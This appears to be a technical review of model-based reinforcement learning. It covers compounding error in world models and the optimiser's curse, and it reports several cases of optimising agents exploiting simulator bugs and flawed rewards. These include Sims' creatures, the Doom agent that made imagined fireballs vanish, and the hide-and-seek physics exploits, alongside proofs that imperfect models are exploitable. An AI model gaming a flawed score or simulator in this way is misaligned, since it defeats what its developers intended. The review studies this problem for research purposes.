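*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that researchers blame compounding for problems that have another cause. The error in the simulation lemma, as a share of the largest possible value, grows only in proportion to the effective horizon (see the first two rows of the table). Jiang points out that no method that learns from single transitions can generally do better. Popular methods that learn values without a model often do worse when they choose a policy, with errors that grow with the square of the horizon.

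On this view, the problem starts with the one-step error. The lemma requires the predicted *probabilities* to be nearly right. Developers can achieve this by training a probabilistic model with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. But many world models predict a single next state, and training only reduces its distance from the recorded one. If a ball hits a post and bounces left or right with equal probability, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error puts the ball halfway between the two outcomes, where it never goes. That prediction may be only a few centimetres from either outcome, but it gives both zero probability, and the model then makes its next prediction from an impossible state.

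Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, shows how an impossible state can also make the predicted reward wrong. In a simple shooting game, a bullseye earns 20 points and any other hit earns 10. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. For some pixels the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model draws a garbled explosion. Garbled explosions never appear in the real game, so a reward function could be perfect on every real image and still give this one any value. Talvitie trained the reward predictor on the model's own images, paired with the points that the same actions earned in the real game. In experiments with flawed models, this sometimes improved play dramatically.

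Jiang adds that training on distance can still work if nearby states have similar values. A two-centimetre error in a ball's predicted position is harmless on an empty floor, but not at the edge of a table.

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) supports Jiang's position. It proves that with maximum likelihood and suitably cautious planning, the amount of data an agent needs hardly depends on the horizon. The proof assumes that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, that the transition rule stays the same over time, that the true rule is among the candidates the learning algorithm considers, and that recorded data cover the policy the agent hopes to match. Long-run problems often break these conditions. For example, a warming ocean changes how fish stocks grow, and if every candidate leaves out temperature,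 none of them can be the true rule.

Experiments also suggest that feeding a model its own predictions is itself a source of error. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compares language models that predict a distant state step by step with ones that never take a predicted state as input, using the same underlying model, data and training recipe. The step-by-step version was less accurate at long horizons, and the gap remained as training improved. When the researchers planted a false fact in the state, the step-by-step version kept carrying it forward, while in the other version the fact's effect faded.

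A graph of error against rollout length can nevertheless exaggerate how much errors compound. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model of how people respond to rewarded advertisements became much less accurate after only one or two predicted steps. But for people with longer histories, even predictions from their true states were worse, because their behaviour was harder to predict. *SkyJEPA* (2026) offers a way to separate the two effects. Its *compounding ratio* divides the error of a rollout by the error of the same model when it receives the true state at every step. A ratio above 1 indicates that feeding the model its own predictions increased the error. For small four-rotor drones, a model that predicted a compressed internal code had a lower ratio over long rollouts than one that predicted the physical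 state directly.

Jiang's argument explains why some models' predictions become unreliable much sooner than the horizon alone would suggest, which gives developers a reason to check the loss function before they shorten the rollout. But a simulator of distant consequences will rarely meet the conditions under which rolling forward adds almost no error.

### Short rollouts from real states

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies for compounding error and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. The simplest remedy is to end the rollout before the error grows large.

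*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the best-known method of this kind. It replaces a few long rollouts from the start of a task with many short ones from the middle. The program picks a state at random from the agent's real experience, lets the current policy act in the model for k steps, and adds the predicted transitions to the policy's training data. A 1,000-step task does not need a 1,000-step rollout, because real experience supplies starting points throughout the task.

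Janner and colleagues first derived a guarantee for MBPO's branched rollouts that was strongest when the rollout length k was zero, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed the worst case for how the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured the error, it did grow, but more slowly for models with more training data. With the measured error in the formula, using the model for at least one step becomes worthwhile once the model is accurate enough.

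In simulated control tasks, MBPO learned faster than earlier methods that used a model, and it eventually performed as well as the best methods without one. Its models were probabilistic and trained by maximum likelihood, the kind of training Jiang's argument supports, but short rollouts were still the most useful. According to Luo and colleagues, researchers who follow this approach typically keep rollouts under ten steps.

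However, a short rollout can't show a late consequence. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works through the extreme case, in which the policy learns only from the first reward of each branch, so later rewards don't affect what it learns. In practice, a critic estimates the later rewards, but critics estimate slow effects poorly. Branching also needs real states from late in the process. There are no records yet from the fortieth year of a fishing rule that began last spring, so a forecast for that year has to simulate the years before it.

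No single rollout length is right in general. The advertising researchers settled on a single step, while *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model seems reliable. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies within the range tested, possibly because the policy earned a reward only for completing the task and short rollouts often stopped before it could do so.

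### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to call the model less often. A multi-step model takes the current state and a sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states at once, without using any predicted state as an input. Luo and colleagues note that this direct prediction may itself be worse, because ten steps of physics are harder to learn than one.

Song and colleagues tried predicting several steps at a time on simulated humanoid robots, with a policy that also proposes several actions at a time. The error of an ordinary one-step model grew much faster over the rollout than that of the multi-step models, but the multi-step error also rose with the length of the sequence. The robots performed best with sequences of two and four steps, and worse with five. Predicting in blocks reduces the number of times that errors feed back, but with blocks this short, a long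 forecast would still require many of them.

MuZero predicts one step at a time but trains on several predictions in a row. It is trained to predict the right rewards, values and moves, not to make its predicted states match the real ones. Jiang analyses a simplified version of this training that uses only the rewards, and shows that it can favour a wrong model when outcomes are partly random. His counterexample amounts to a coin toss that the agent sees before betting on the result, with one point for a correct bet. The true model simulates a new toss, which differs from the recorded one half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A false model that always predicts half a point has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore selects the false model, which values betting on the visible side at half a point instead of one.

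### Training a model on its own mistakes

A model trained only on accurate inputs doesn't learn to recover from inaccurate ones. Talvitie's earlier work suggested running the model alongside the real environment with the same actions, and training it to predict the real next state from its own current state, which may be wrong. The model then learns to correct its errors when it has drifted.

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, apply a similar idea to video. They started from Ctrl-World, a model that predicts five frames at a time from three cameras on and around a robot arm, then uses those frames as the context for the next five. Within seconds of such a rollout, a bowl could dissolve into a shapeless blob. Their extra training works as follows:

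1. The model generates between zero and nine clips in a row from a real starting image, so that its context contains its own accumulated errors.
2. From that point it generates 16 alternative continuations.
3. A program compares each continuation with the real recording of the same actions.
4. Training makes the closer continuations more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers then tested 14-clip rollouts, about 11 seconds long, on recordings held out of training. A standard measure of visible difference from the real video fell by 14% for the external cameras. The new model beat the original in about 98% of paired comparisons, and human raters preferred its videos 80% of the time. Both models still got worse as the rollouts went on.

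Scoring alternatives may not be the main source of the improvement. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version on its own flawed context, but only to reproduce the real frames. It came close to the full method, with a visible difference of 0.119 against the full method's 0.116 for the external cameras and no gap for the wrist camera. Better pictures improved policy evaluation only modestly. Over three tasks and three policies, the correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.796 to 0.822, although the model made smaller mistakes in ranking the policies.

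Some developers add artificial errors instead of waiting for the model to make its own. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to past frames during training so that the model learns to cope with imperfect context. The model predicts compressed images and runs at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. A person can operate the simulated robot for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down, whereas some models lose the scene within seconds. *Subchunk Rollouts* reports that a comparison model badly corrupted its longest rollouts within 100 steps.

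A model can generate ten minutes of stable video without predicting accurately for that long. Wang and colleagues compared their model's output with real recordings over 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Its average squared pixel error over that period was 0.005, against 0.012 for the next best model. For the remaining minutes, the evidence is that the scene still looks right, but a mug can look solid and be in the wrong place. A model could also become stable by shrinking differences that would grow in the real world, so that in the extreme case every rollout would end with the same tidy table, whatever the robot had done.

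The model was useful for judging policies on short tasks. Wang and colleagues ran policies on four tasks, both in the model and on a real robot, using 20 starting positions per task and runs of 200 to 600 steps. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. On three of the four tasks, the policies tended to do slightly better in the model than on the robot.

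## How an optimising agent exploits a simulator's errors

The errors described so far can raise or lower a policy's score. A world model that misplaces a mug, for example, makes some robot policies look better than they are and others look worse. But once someone uses the scores to choose a policy, or trains a policy to raise its score, the errors no longer cancel out. An overrated policy is more likely to be selected than an equally good one that is underrated, so the selected policy's score is usually too high.

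### Choosing the best-looking policy

Suppose a developer compares 100 robot policies, each of which succeeds in 50% of its attempts. The simulator's score for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of the 100 scores is close to 50%, but the developer picks the policy with the highest score, which will be about 75% on average. That policy is no better than the other 99, so the extra 25 points are all error.

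Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it occurs even when each estimate is right on average. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten options, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million. The bias grows slowly with the number of options, but a computer can easily search through a million plans.

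*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, gives a one-line proof for two options with estimates μ̂₁ and μ̂₂:

E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(E[μ̂₁], E[μ̂₂])

E stands for the average over all possible errors. The left-hand side is the average of the higher estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the right-hand side is the true value of the better option. The two sides differ because an error that raises the leading estimate raises the maximum by the full amount, but an error that lowers it far enough puts the other estimate ahead, so the maximum falls by less than the error.

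An inflated score can mislead a developer without leading to a worse choice. All 100 robot policies would have done equally well, so the only harm is that the developer expects 75% and gets 50%. Smith and Winkler confirmed in their 2007 correction to the original paper that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because an option that is clearly better tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its score.

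The developer can end up choosing a worse policy when the simulator is more reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose the developer adds a policy that really succeeds 60% of the time, and the simulator scores it correctly because the policy behaves much like those in the training data. At least one of the other hundred, which really succeed 50% of the time, will almost certainly score above 60%, because that takes only one overestimate of more than 10 points. The developer then picks that policy over the better one. A search for the highest score therefore tends to favour the policies that the simulator predicts least reliably.

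Fresh rollouts of the winner will on average bring its score back to 50% if the error was pure chance, but not if it came from the simulator's bias.

### Going where there are no data

The robot example used a list of policies fixed before the test, but a learning algorithm changes its policy after each batch of rollouts. It always moves toward higher predicted reward, even when that leads to situations nobody has data from.

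The small fishery shows how severe the consequences can be. Its model predicts that the stock will return to 100 tonnes every year, however much the fleet leaves. Suppose the real stock recovers to 100 tonnes only if the fleet leaves at least 30, and otherwise collapses permanently. The model's data come from cautious years in which the fleet always left at least 50 tonnes and the stock returned to 100. The model therefore fits every record perfectly, and it would also pass a test on records the developers had held back, since those come from the same cautious fleet.

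| Catch each year (tonnes) | Left after the first season | Ten-year catch in the model | Ten-year catch in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 70 | 30 | 700 | 700 |
| 80 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

A policy that tries to catch 80 tonnes a year lands 80 tonnes in the first season and nothing in the other nine, but the model gives it a score of 800.

An optimiser that starts from a catch of 50 tonnes will raise it step by step, and the increase to 70 tonnes is a real improvement. Nothing in the model shows that the optimiser should stop there, so it continues to 100, where the real return is a tenth of the predicted one. If the managers had used the same model only to compare catches of 40 and 50 tonnes, they would have got the right answer. More records from the same fleet would not have revealed the error, because those records contain no year with a small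 remaining stock.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that an accurate model can fail in this way even with unlimited data from a randomised experiment. In the paper's example, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose up to a peak, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the benefit peaks at 100, at 99% of the maximum dose. A straight line fitted to the data has a typical error of only about 6 points, because very few doses fall in the last 1%. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the model's best dose is the maximum, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero.

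A common defence against the optimiser's curse is to choose a policy with a model trained on one half of the data and evaluate it with a model trained on the other half. This works when the errors are random noise that differs between the halves, but in the dose example both halves produce the same line and the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was a model's estimate, and in 35 the estimate came from the same model used to choose the decision.

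To see how large the false gains could be, one study built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to 43 locations so that as many as possible find work. In this version, no assignment could change the expected employment rate, but the standard method still reported gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range that earlier studies had estimated for real refugees. This does not show that the real gains were false, and one of the earlier research teams has since responded with estimates that do not rely on a model.

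In the dose and refugee examples, each decision is a single step. In a rollout, an action also changes the state the next prediction starts from, so a policy can gradually move away from the data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how, when a policy is trained in imagination, the imagined experience follows whatever the current policy does, and errors compound along the paths it takes.

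### Physics engines with bugs

Researchers saw optimisers exploit errors in hand-built simulators long before learned world models were common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who had used simulated evolution, which copies and varies the highest-scoring designs over many generations.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated their motion with a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when a body part moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small parts very quickly, gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

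Three years later, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied forces so large that the stored number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which it scored as an extremely gentle landing.

Other strange results came from a badly chosen score in a simulator that was working properly. Before the swimmers, Sims had tried to evolve walking by rewarding average speed over ten seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Their fall obeyed the simulated physics, so this was reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, makes the same distinction between flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment. A hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in the physics engine MuJoCo had flaws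 in its environment. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the engine let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

The problem persists with more capable search methods. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions, and scored each arrangement with an optics simulator. The first winning designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The researchers' coding agent added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The search then produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping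 panels. The simulator did not account for the shadows between them, so several panels could absorb the same light. After further patches prevented this, the best design beat an earlier human one with the same panel area by 2.9%.

Patching works here because each exploit depends on a particular omission or piece of code, and because floating solar panels are obviously absurd. A yearly catch of 80 tonnes is harder to spot as an error, since someone would have to know about the 30-tonne threshold to object to it. A learned model also usually has no single line of code to correct.

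### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case in a learned simulator comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). The real environment was a scenario from the video game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The world model learned from 10,000 runs in which the agent acted at random, and a small policy was then trained entirely inside the model.

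In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. Movement has neither effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their policy could also read the world model's internal memory, whereas a player of the real game sees only the screen. This let the policy learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

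They made this harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions, through a setting called temperature. For each temperature they trained a policy in the model and then tested it in 100 runs of the actual game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
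| (random actions) | – | 210 |

Anyone who chose among the five policies by their imagined scores would have picked the worst one, which survived for less time in the game than an agent acting at random. The policy trained in the model with a temperature of 1.15 did best. It also did better in the game than in training, because the noisy model was harder than the game itself.

At the lowest temperature, the model became almost deterministic and its monsters did not shoot no matter what the agent did, so nearly any behaviour earned close to the maximum score. The vanishing fireballs are the clearer case of exploitation, because the policy had learned actions that caused the error.

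Adding randomness to the simulator is still a common defence, but the simulated scores alone could not have shown Ha and Schmidhuber how much to add. As they raised the temperature, which controls the randomness, the simulated scores fell steadily, while scores in the actual game rose and then fell. They found the best setting by playing the actual game.

Video models for robots have a similar weakness. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors in a long rollout can lead the model to show a completed task when the same actions would have failed in reality, and reinforcement learning then steers the policy toward these false successes. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), adds that very random exploration makes the robot's movements less smooth, which causes the model to hallucinate more. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that near misses are especially difficult to model because a small error in the action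 separates success from failure. Its developers therefore trained their model on recordings of near misses as well as successes.

Exploitation does not always show up. Spieler and Behnke compared their planner's predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and found only small differences over 30 test episodes. They think this is probably because the planner looks just a few steps ahead and replans after every action. A policy trained on long imagined runs does not have these protections.

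### A ten-hero game, judged from outside

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested what happens without those protections by training a policy only on imagined runs of 1,400 steps. Agents like Dreamer usually imagine 15 to 20 steps. The real environment was itself a video game, in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes, destroy each other's defensive towers and try to bring down the enemy's base. A game involves 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 steps. The policy controlled all five heroes on one team and played against a neural network supplied with the game.

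The world model predicted each unit's position, health and other properties as numbers. Hand-written rules covered a few things, such as when new units appear, and the model learned the rest, including how units move and fight and how towers are destroyed. It trained on its own predictions for up to 4,096 steps at a time.

Kieto used real games only to record data for the world model and to test policies, and never trained the policy on their rewards. Kieto also chose policies on one set of real games and reported results on a fresh set. One early policy that looked best on the first set won 45% of those games but only 34% of the fresh ones. The optimiser's curse had inflated the first score even though the tests took place in the real environment.

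The first policies won no real games. The win rate reached 33.7% after Kieto lengthened the imagined runs, rewarded victory, used more computing power and adjusted the other rewards. The biggest improvement came when Kieto halved the reward for experience points, which the model overestimated, and added rewards for progress such as damaging towers.

#### Collapse without a warning

Kieto then set up a continuous loop based on an older scheme called Dyna. The newest policy played real games, the world model trained on the recordings, and the policy trained further in the updated model. In two runs of this loop, the policy's wins in real games rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. After each collapse, the program restored an earlier policy and resumed training, but the wins collapsed again. One run's learning rate was six times lower than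 the other's, but it collapsed in just as few updates.

Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model gave a useful warning to stop training. During the collapse in the slower run, the correlation with real wins was 0.23 for imagined reward, 0.29 for imagined experience points, 0.16 for imagined deaths and −0.10 for the state of the team's own towers. The randomness of the policy's choices had the strongest correlation, at −0.37.

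In the real games, kills and deaths both fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, and games dragged on until the time limit, which counted as not winning. The heroes were learning to avoid fights. The model predicted too much reward for gathering experience in safety, and the reward function also penalised deaths, so a hero who stayed away from the enemy scored well in the model's simulated games. The collapse therefore came from both a wrong forecast and a badly chosen reward.

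#### Wrong on the policy's own games

Kieto also tested the version of the world model from before the loop. On recordings like those it had learned from, it predicted about the right number of tower falls. On 100 games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. Only 29% of the falls it predicted were correct, down from 71% on the older recordings. After 200 steps, its errors in the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change. Because fallen towers bring a team closer to victory, the extra predicted falls made the policy look better than it was.

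Continuous retraining reduced the predicted number of tower falls to 1.16 times the real number. It also cut the average error in a hero's position after 200 steps from 22.8 to 9.7 squares. To test whether these improvements led to a better policy, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same policy in each for 40 updates, twice. The policy won 53% of real games before this training, 49.0% after training in the old model, and 58.2% after training in the new one. The difference between the two models was 9.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.7.

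The collapses happened while the loop was already retraining the model, so better data alone were not enough to prevent them. The second remedy was an anchor, the policy that had done best so far in real games. Kieto added a penalty when the action probabilities of the policy in training differed from the anchor's. A new policy could replace the anchor only if it won at least nine more games than the anchor out of 300 not used in training or earlier selection. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while an anchor prevented it. Kieto combined the two in the loop, which then ran for 69 updates without a reset.

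The final policy won 421 of 600 untouched games (70.2%) when it played as radiant, one of the game's two sides, and none when it played as dire, the other. The game strongly favours radiant, which wins every time the supplied network plays against itself. The dire result is therefore weak evidence against the training method. But the supplied network also wins as radiant in less than half the time the new policy takes, so the new policy is clearly not the better player.

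The policy's strengths and weaknesses resemble those of the model. The retrained model predicted roughly the right number of tower falls, and the policy destroyed about ten towers per game, compared with six for the supplied network. The model produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, almost never at the right moment, and the policy rarely stunned an enemy before killing it. Heroes in the model died less than half as often as they should have, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. Kieto suggests that a policy can only become as good at each part of a game as the model is at predicting it. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet tested whether improving one part of the model improves the matching skill. The policy had also played in much the same style before the loop began.

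### What the remedies need

Kieto's remedies worked because real games were easy to run. The project played about 46,000 of them, mostly to choose between policies. These games came to roughly 0.2 billion real steps, compared with 0.5 billion imagined ones. Kieto ran the full loop in its final form only once, so another run might end well above or below 70%.

*World-VLA-Loop* uses a similar cycle for robots, training the world model further on recordings of the improved policy. Real robot trials cost more than games, but a robot that fails to close a drawer can usually try again.

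The fishery would be much harder to repair this way. The model could learn about the threshold from its own experience only after a season that left fewer than 30 tonnes in the water, and the first such season would end the fishery. An anchor that kept the policy close to the proven catch of 50 tonnes would be safer. The fleet would never reach 80, but it might never reach the better catch of 70 either. Before moving the anchor, the managers would have to try a larger catch in the real sea and see what happened to the stock. They could also deduct points for any plan that leaves less than 50 tonnes, because the model has no data there. This uncertainty penalty requires no new catches, but it would count against the safe catch of 70 as well as the ruinous catch of 80.

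## What can be proved about exploitable models

In the small fishery, a yearly catch of 80 tonnes has a higher value than a catch of 50 in the model, but a lower value in the real sea. Under the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, this reversal makes the model exploitable. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the model, with the same rewards and discount factor in both. A reversal is then a pair of policies, π and π′, for which

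Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) but J(π) < J(π′)

Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies are available. If the managers consider only catches of 40 and 50 tonnes, their model is wrong but not exploitable. The paper's main theorem shows that this protection disappears once an agent can vary its behaviour freely.

### Why almost every wrong model has a reversal

The simplest proof allows policies that toss a coin at the start of a run and stick with the result. Suppose policy A is worth 100 and policy B is worth 0 in both the model and reality, while policy C is worth 60 in the model and 40 in reality. The model ranks all three correctly. A fourth policy that follows A on heads and B on tails is worth 50 in both, so it ranks below C in the model but above C in reality. If the model misplaces C at all on the scale from B to A, some weighting of the coin produces a reversal. *Defining and Characterizing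 Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument for reward functions, and it also works for transition models.

Most agents have no such coin to remember. Their policies are stationary, which means that the probability of each action depends only on the current state. The theorem covers these policies under four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The set of available policies contains an open subset. In other words, there is at least one policy whose action probabilities the agent can change slightly, in any combination of states, without leaving the set.
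- Neither the model nor reality gives every policy the same value.
- The model and reality are not equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all policies in exactly the same order, ties included.

Under these conditions the model is always exploitable. Two rankings can differ without any reversal if one has a tie where the other has a preference, so the last condition is weaker than exploitability. The theorem rules out rankings that differ only in this way. A wrong model can still be equivalent to reality. If a robot can fall into either of two pits, cannot climb out of them and gets no reward in either, a model that predicts the wrong pit will value every policy correctly.

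The proof for stationary policies depends on how small changes in a policy affect its value. Suppose the fishery has good years and poor years, and a policy sets the probability p of a large catch in a good year and the probability q of a large catch in a poor year. Starting from some policy, raising p by one percentage point adds 3 tonnes to the value both in the model and in reality. Raising q by one point adds 1 tonne in the model and 2 tonnes in reality. But if the manager lowers p by one point and raises q by two, the value falls by 1 tonne in the model and rises by 1 tonne in reality.

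These rates of change make up the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the value fastest. If the gradients of the two value functions point in different directions at any policy, there is a small step that raises one value and lowers the other. Such a step is impossible only if the gradients point the same way at every policy. The paper proves that the model and reality would then rank all policies identically, which the fourth condition excludes. Proving that the rankings would match is the hard part. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement within a small region of policies extends to all the others.

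Reversals can occur even among good or nearly deterministic policies. The theorem applies to the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. It also applies to the set of policies that choose one action with at least 99% probability in every state. Both sets contain an open subset. For instance, a policy that chooses one action with 99.5% probability in every state stays above 99% after any small enough change. An agent restricted to such policies can still make small trades like the one between p and q, and the model can get the terms of the trade wrong.

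The theorem doesn't strictly cover robots with continuous positions or agents that see only part of the state, and the paper leaves both to future work. It may also not cover large neural-network policies. A network with fewer weights than there are states cannot adjust its behaviour in every state independently, so its policies contain no open subset. The first half of the argument still applies to such a network. If the two gradients with respect to its weights differ in direction at any point, a small step produces a reversal. Reversals are therefore likely for these agents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

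### Recasting a wrong forecast as a wrong score

The theorem extends an earlier result about reward hacking, in which the forecast is right but the score is wrong. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the same kinds of policy sets, two reward functions that differ in their rankings must reverse some pair of policies, unless one of them values all policies equally. Their proof for stationary policies relies on the fact that when only the rewards change, a policy visits each state as often as before, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by those visits. A different transition model changes the visits themselves, so that proof did not carry over, but the newer one covers both kinds of change.

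Any case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. In the fishery, the sea stays real, but the score counts the tonnes the fleet plans to catch instead of the tonnes it lands. A plan to catch 80 tonnes a year then scores 800 over ten years, and a plan to catch 50 scores 500, exactly as in the faulty model. In general, the construction rewards each combination of state and action according to how much more often the wrongly preferred policy visits it than the better policy does.

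The reverse does not hold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes an example with two states, in each of which one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second never does, and a third does so in only one of the states. The first policy is the best and the second is the worst, whatever the transitions between states. Negating the reward would reverse that order, but no error in the transition model could.

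Finite lists of policies are different because they contain no open subset. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list, there is a safe reward function that does not value all the policies equally and ranks them differently from the true one. It is safe because it never reverses the true ranking of a pair, though it may, for example, turn some preferences into ties. The newer paper adds a mild condition that their statement had omitted. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. If it earns rewards only for the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. But if it earns rewards only for the attic, cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two.

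There is no such guarantee for transition models. In the example with two states, every model ranks the three policies identically, so no model is both different and safe. This case is harmless because no model can be exploited there. But developers who want to simplify a simulator cannot conclude from the theory of rewards that a different but safe model exists. No one knows a simple general condition for when a short list of policies is safe, either. Even the list with only two policies, 50 and 80 tonnes, allows a reversal.

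### Reversals that are tiny or out of reach

The reversals in the proof come from arbitrarily small steps, so the two policies may differ only slightly in value. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) shows, however, that the model ranks two policies correctly if their true values differ by more than twice the model's largest possible value error.

An optimiser may also never find a reversed pair. The definition includes policies that do extremely well in reality but score badly in the simulator, and a search for high simulated scores is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, which they call arguably too strict. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) regard exploitation as essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but say that in practice it is concentrated where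 the model is uncertain.

Large errors in a model can leave its ranking of policies intact if the policies share them. If a model overrates one policy by 20 points and another by 18, its estimate of the gap between them is off by only 2 points. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a limit on ranking errors that separates the shared part of the error from the part specific to each policy. The shared part may still matter if the two policies spend their time in different states, because it then adds up differently for each.

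They tested this on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, with a physics engine as the real environment. For each task they compared 45 policies over 500-step runs. The learned model ranked about 98% of the 990 policy pairs correctly for the cheetah and about 90% for the walker. Choosing the best policy was harder than these figures suggest. When the pool of candidates grew from 8 to 32, the loss from choosing the policy the model ranked highest rose by about three quarters for the walker, as the optimiser's curse would predict, but shrank for the cheetah.

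Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps against the frozen model. This produced reversals in 30% of cases for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. On average, real returns fell in both tasks, and simulated returns fell by less. One cheetah policy's return dropped from 329 to 150 in the physics engine but rose slightly in the model, from 371.6 to 372.9, so a developer watching only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the drop.

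### How far ahead a model is safe

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a relaxed definition with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies for which

Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′) > ε and J(π′) − J(π) > ε

The model and reality must therefore disagree by a clear margin on both sides. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, ε = 1 is the most an agent can earn in one step.

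Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single transition. The paper proves that no policies can form an ε-reversal as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The proof starts from Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the model's error in any one policy's value. In an ε-reversal, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. An ε-reversal is therefore impossible if the lemma's bound is at most ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

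For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability is safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error tenfold, to 0.1%, only about triples the safe horizon, to about 33 steps.

Nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. Suppose a fleet can fish in the north or the south, and each year's catch is worth 1. In reality, fishing in the south carries a 1% chance each year of permanent closure, but the model assigns that risk to the north. At an effective horizon of 11, always fishing in the north is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while always fishing in the south is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the model. The model's error is exactly 1 in both cases, and it is larger at any longer horizon.

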